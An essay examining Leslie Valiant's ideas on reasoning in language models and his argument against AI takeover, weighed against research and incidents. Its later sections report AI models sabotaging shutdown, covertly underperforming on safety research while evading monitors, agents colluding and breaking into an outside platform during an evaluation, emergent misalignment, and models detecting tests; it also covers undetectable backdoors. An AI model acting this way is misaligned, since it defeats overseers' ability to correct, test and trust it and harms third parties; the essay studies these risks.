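Errors can make later errors more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), asked models to keep a running total over many turns. Models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the problem. The experiment shows why high accuracy on single steps can't guarantee a sound chain of steps, but it doesn't show that current systems fail in this way, because reasoning models are now standard.

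Models also produce false statements that sound confident. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, declined to answer 52 per cent and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. It made far fewer errors with similar accuracy, mainly because it often declined to answer when it would otherwise have had to guess.

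Error rates are lower in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reported that 4.8 per cent of the reasoning model's answers to typical ChatGPT requests, with web access, contained a major factual error, down from 22 per cent for the earlier model o3. These figures are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Still, an error in one answer out of 21 illustrates Valiant's warning, because the user can't tell from the average which answer is wrong.

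Learning theory helps to explain such errors. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) presented work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI and others that compares producing true statements with the simpler task of recognizing them. Suppose a model's probabilities are well calibrated and there are many more possible false statements than true ones. The model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier is wrong at a rate r on an equal mixture of true and false statements, then at least about 2r of what the model writes is false. This is because the model is fairly likely to write any false statement that the classifier accepts.

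No classifier can recognize a fact that has no pattern behind it and rarely appears in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A finished product can still avoid such errors by looking facts up or saying "I don't know". But later training often discourages this, because most tests give "I don't know" no more points than a wrong answer. Vempala proposes giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. If an error loses three points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

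### Valiant's remedy

Valiant wants to build better reasoning into the models themselves. On 15 May 2026 he gave a talk called "Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models", whose abstract appears in ACM EIGTRUST's *Webinar Speakers*. It is based on his paper "Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models". Two years earlier he had told Carroll that principled reasoning about everything language models discuss would probably take too much computation, but he now thinks it may be feasible.

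His method adds a stage before training. Language-analysis software finds the objects and relations in a text and inserts them as extra labels. In the scene from the previous section, Bob has insulted Joe, and Sue likes Joe. The software would attach these labels to the three names:

Bob: Insulted¹
Joe: Insulted², Likes²
Sue: Likes¹

The number 1 marks the person who insults or likes, and 2 marks the person who is insulted or liked. A fairly standard model then trains on the enriched text and learns to predict the labels as well as the words. It can learn, for instance, that someone in Sue's position tends to take revenge on someone in Bob's. Because the model outputs the labels, it can use them in its next step. Valiant argues that current models lose any such information between steps. Developers could keep much of their present software and hardware.

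With the labels in place, the condition for revenge becomes an OR of many ANDs, each combining four labels at particular positions in the text. Valiant showed in 1984 that such rules are PAC learnable if the number of conditions in each AND is fixed. Learning them can still take an enormous amount of computation, because a text of 1,000 words and four conditions could have 1,000^4, or a trillion, combinations of positions. If related words always lay within 20 words of each other, there would be only about 20^4, or 160,000. Valiant expects related words to be close together often enough to make learning feasible, but he has not tested this.

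Valiant proves that a formula of this kind makes correct predictions in any scene where no relation occurs more than once. Repetition can cause errors because the labels don't record which individuals each relation connects. If the text adds that Joan likes Bill, then Joan carries the label Likes¹, just as Sue does, and the formula wrongly predicts that Joan will take revenge too. Valiant replies that a real system would learn a different function that had passed tests on real text, and that it could decline to make such predictions where a relation is repeated. The first reply relies on testing instead of proof. Under the second, the system might often decline to predict, since a single news report may use "said" a dozen times.

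Robust Logic's guarantee would cover chains of rules, whether learned or programmed, as long as the rules stay accurate while the scene changes. Valiant knows of no similar guarantee for current models, which chain pieces of text. But his guarantee assumes the labels are correct. If the software labels "him" as Bob when it refers to Joe, the model will reason correctly from a wrong description of the scene.

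The paper reports no experiments with the new method and mentions only the small 2008 study of Robust Logic. Valiant writes that the proposal needs empirical testing. One reason to doubt the proposal is that general-purpose learning from raw data has often beaten methods that prepare the data by hand. Valiant accepts that this happens when data are practically unlimited, but argues that reasoning matters most in new situations, for which there are few examples.

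The energy savings are also only a hope so far. In today's standard design, the main part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length, because the model compares every piece of text with every other. Valiant hopes explicit labels would allow simpler designs whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

Even if the method works, it would help with only some errors. It could stop a model from confusing who insulted whom, but it could not supply a birthday that rarely appears in the training data.

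### Learning theory in alignment research

Vempala's theorem is part of a broader effort to apply learning theory to AI safety. In June 2026, STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, held a workshop called *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*. It brought together work that uses learning theory, cryptography and statistics to make AI systems trustworthy and align them with people's preferences.

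Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply similar reasoning to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They propose to train the agent through debate, in which copies of a model argue about an answer and a judge decides which copy wins. Their argument requires four claims to be true: the agent has become good at debating, success in debate implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The last claim is necessary because training can make dishonesty rare on average without ruling it out in a particular case, which is the reason Valiant gave Carroll.

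The third claim is open to the most common objection to PAC-style guarantees, that they assume new cases will resemble the training examples. Deployed systems are given new tasks, and some users deliberately search for inputs that make them fail. Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent while it is in use, so that it adapts as its work changes. This can limit the number of errors over time, but it can't prevent the first error in a new kind of situation, and a single error might cause a disaster.

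Ordinary testing can't remove the worry either. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer could give a classifier a secret trigger that changes its answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only observes the classifier's answers can distinguish it from one without the trigger.

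## Which fears about AI does Valiant accept, and how would he keep machines safe?

Valiant thinks AI is dangerous in the way other powerful technologies are, but he does not share the fear that machines will seize power for themselves. He gave his reasons in his 2013 and 2024 books and in interviews, all before AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, came into wide use. His May 2026 paper and talk are about whether people can trust what language models write.

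### Machines without a will to survive

*Probably Approximately Correct* (2013) treats machines as ecorithms, algorithms that learn from their environment, and has a section called "Need We Fear Artificial Intelligence?" In a passage quoted in On Memetics' *Memes and the "machines only do what you tell them to" fallacy* (2015), Valiant calls survival the most singular capability of living things, which have had billions of years to become good at it. He sees no reason to give it to robots. He thinks that even robots more intelligent than people would not put their own survival first unless people went out of their way to make them. He compares them to domesticated animals and expects they would let people switch them off.

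The AI pioneer Yann LeCun makes much the same argument. In a passage that appears in *The Selfish Machine*, he says that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need to evolve a survival instinct.

*On Memetics* objects that survival is useful for almost any goal, so nobody has to program it in. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. The argument assumes that the robot plans ahead, knows what an off switch does and puts fetching the coffee above obeying the person at the switch. Customers pay for the first two abilities, so developers who want Valiant to be right have to change the third and build robots that put obedience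 above the task.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested this in 2025 by giving models maths problems and warning them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 runs out of 100, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it plainly that shutdown took priority over the maths, it stopped resisting. So the experiment gives little support to the idea of a survival instinct, but it counts against Valiant's prediction, because o3 resisted without the "extreme survival training" that he thought a machine would need.

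Selection could also produce a drive to survive. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio's warning that AIs could come under a kind of evolutionary pressure to behave selfishly, as animals do. Valiant's comparison with domesticated animals suggests a reply, since dogs and cattle were also shaped by selection, but by breeders who kept the docile ones. Developers likewise choose which models to keep, but they can select only for the obedience they observe, so a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching would still pass.

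### The argument against a singularity

In later interviews Valiant relied more on people's understanding of machines than on what machines will want. He told Quanta Magazine in 2016 that people will understand the intelligence they put into machines the way they understand the physics of explosives, well enough to generally avoid unintended damage. He conceded that a system that learns from its environment might, in some environments, behave in harmful ways nobody could foresee.

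Chapter 11 of *The Importance of Being Educable* ends with a section called "No Technological Singularity". The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding and control. Valiant told Carroll that arguments for it usually rest on "some sort of mysticism", in which machines become superintelligent in a way that nobody understands and then take over. His own argument has roughly these steps:

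1. Machines will become more capable by doing more of what people can define, namely learning, reasoning and taking in theories.
2. People understand these processes, which they also carry out themselves.
3. People who understand a technology this well can keep it under some control by taking precautions, although accidents will still happen.
4. AI is therefore a dangerous science like chemistry, and the idea that machines will take over without people letting them is "a misplaced fear".

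The second step is less reassuring than it seems. Valiant told Remarkable People that mankind is a greater threat to its own survival than AI is. People learn, reason and take in theories, and some of them use these abilities to seize power. If machines will have the same abilities, we need a further reason to expect them to behave better. The obvious candidate is Valiant's 2013 claim that machines lack our evolved drive to survive, so his later argument still depends on his earlier one.

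Other winners of the Turing Award disagree with the conclusion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports Geoffrey Hinton's view that the new beings will soon be much smarter than people. Hinton, Bengio and Joseph Sifakis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Russell also signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence described in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Valiant, who compares AI to nuclear weapons, agrees with them that it is dangerous, but they disagree about whether it differs in kind from every earlier technology.

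### What he does fear

Valiant said on Remarkable People that people may misuse AI or have accidents with it, as they may with chemistry. He also separates control from other capabilities, so a machine may be very capable without having the power to decide anything. He called it absurd to give a machine control if people aren't sure what it will do to them.

His more unusual fear follows from educability. A system that learns only from examples can already pick up a political slant from its training text, and people disagree about which slant it should have. With an educable machine "the problems pile up", because someone can tell it a system of beliefs. Nobody knows which beliefs are best to teach people, so giving machines human capabilities would not settle what to teach them. He told Carroll it would be very easy to educate machines to do things people don't want. According to Cummins,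 the 2024 book ends with a plea for humankind to guard against destructive belief systems, which are dangerous in people too.

Valiant does not seem alarmed by the loss of work to machines. He expects a mixed economy in which machines do some things and people do others, and he told Carroll that we shouldn't be upset by this.

To guard against these dangers, Valiant thinks people should withhold control from machines they can't predict, test AI as thoroughly as companies test new drugs, and take care over what they teach it. In 2013 he had already urged AI researchers to plan teaching materials as schools plan a curriculum, from simple ideas to complex ones. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor Blog's *Probably Approximately Correct* (2016) was unconvinced, because children learn a great deal before they start school, with little guidance about the order, and progress in AI seemed to be coming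 from learning without a teacher.

The content of lessons matters a great deal, though the reviewer had a point about their order. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the code stayed the same but the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. These results support Valiant's caution about teaching materials, but they also show how hard his advice is to follow, since a careful teacher would have to know what the machine will learn from each lesson.

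### Understanding the process and predicting the result

Betley's result is also relevant to the second and third steps of Valiant's argument. During training, a program repeatedly measures the model's error and slightly changes each of billions of numbers to reduce it. Engineers know exactly how this process works, but that doesn't tell them what the finished model will do. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that we can't understand how neural networks compute what they do, and that for the most part we can only look at their inputs and outputs. He compares them to arbitrary computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program computes. Programmers usually know how their own programs are supposed to work, but nobody has that knowledge of a trained network.

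Even correct results can be hard to follow. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical proofs in October 2026, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of them yet.

OpenAI described a more troubling case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly missed this. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had designed the training and could inspect every number in the model, so it understood the process about as well as anyone can, but it did not find the exact cause. The drop was associated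 with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The case looks rather like Valiant's fear about beliefs, because a machine had acquired values and applied them where its makers did not expect it to.

Valiant can reasonably reply that safety doesn't require complete understanding. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Valiant claimed only that machines would be predictable enough, and he told Carroll that drug tests can't be foolproof either.

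This reply changes the argument, though, because confidence now depends on a particular system's record rather than on our understanding of learning in general. Aviation built its record over decades by investigating crashes that each harmed a limited number of people. Someone who fears an AI takeover can accept everything Valiant says about planes and still doubt that people would get a second chance after one.

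### Self-improvement without mysticism

Valiant's charge of mysticism doesn't fit the usual case for a singularity, because each step of self-improvement could consist of the learning and reasoning he describes. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement as an ordinary research topic, alongside language and neural networks. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Agar (2016) summarizes it in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, repeated self-improvement would soon produce a being that could drive humanity extinct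 and might form the goal of doing so.

He could answer that the steps might be slow. The AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in 2017 that science already improves its own tools but doesn't explode, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, but not with the claim that an explosion is impossible. Agar accepts that some risk remains, but thinks it is rational to assume people will solve the control problem. He also thinks it is wrong to delay the benefits of AI for fear of something very improbable.

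The evidence from the companies is mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

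A count of completed tasks doesn't measure how much faster the whole field moves, because the remaining tasks can limit its pace. The reports therefore don't show that an explosion has begun. But they do describe self-improvement as a routine part of engineering, which Valiant's 2024 argument leaves out. If self-improvement speeds up, people will have less time to test each system before the next arrives, and his safeguards depend on that time.

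### Who lets the machines take control?

Valiant's conclusion does not rule out people letting machines take over, which they could do without ever deciding to. In *Dialogue with Turing Award winner* (Li, Zheng and Cheng, 2025), Sifakis says that people who hand their judgement to AI out of laziness or convenience risk weakening their free will and sense of responsibility.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, people lose the power to insist on their interests. Competition pushes everyone to rely more on machines. A firm that makes its trading system wait for a person to approve each decision will lose money to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a market in which everyone waits. People could lose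 power this way without any machine rebelling, and Valiant's mixed economy could be an early stage of that loss.

He could reply that chemistry faces the same pressure. A factory can save money by dumping its waste, and governments stop this with laws that also bind its competitors. The comparison is fair, but it means that withholding control is a task for governments and can't be left to each user's good sense. Laws alone may also be too blunt. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi argued in her August 2026 talk for ACM EIGTRUST that regulation and corporate rules are necessary but too slow and too coarse to constrain an AI agent while it is running. She would also build constraints into the system's own reasoning.

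Machines can also gain access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This resembles another danger that Bengio described to DW, in which an AI pursues a goal that people gave it through a subgoal that does too much harm.

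Valiant could reasonably class the break-in as an accident, and one intrusion is very far from a takeover. But it is still awkward for his assumption that people decide how much control a machine has, because the agents got past the limits people had set and needed no survival drive to do it.

### Drug tests and AI audits

Valiant's comparison with drugs suggests stricter regulation of AI than current American policy requires. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown a regulator that the drug is safe and effective. It tests the drug on a few people before testing it on many.

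The main AI commitments so far are voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but this is not the same as a regulator approving a product.

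Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to Valiant's model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft bill in Congress. Under that draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas drug law puts the burden of proof on the company.

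Even strict testing can't rule out rare disasters. Suppose a system completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. The test therefore gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below one in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to 1,000 serious failures daily. Drug regulators have the same problem with rare side effects, so they keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale.

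The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in the test as it will in use. That assumption is safer for drugs, which can't detect a trial, than for AI models. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass any number of test tasks, so examiners would also have to monitor it in use or make the test indistinguishable from real work.
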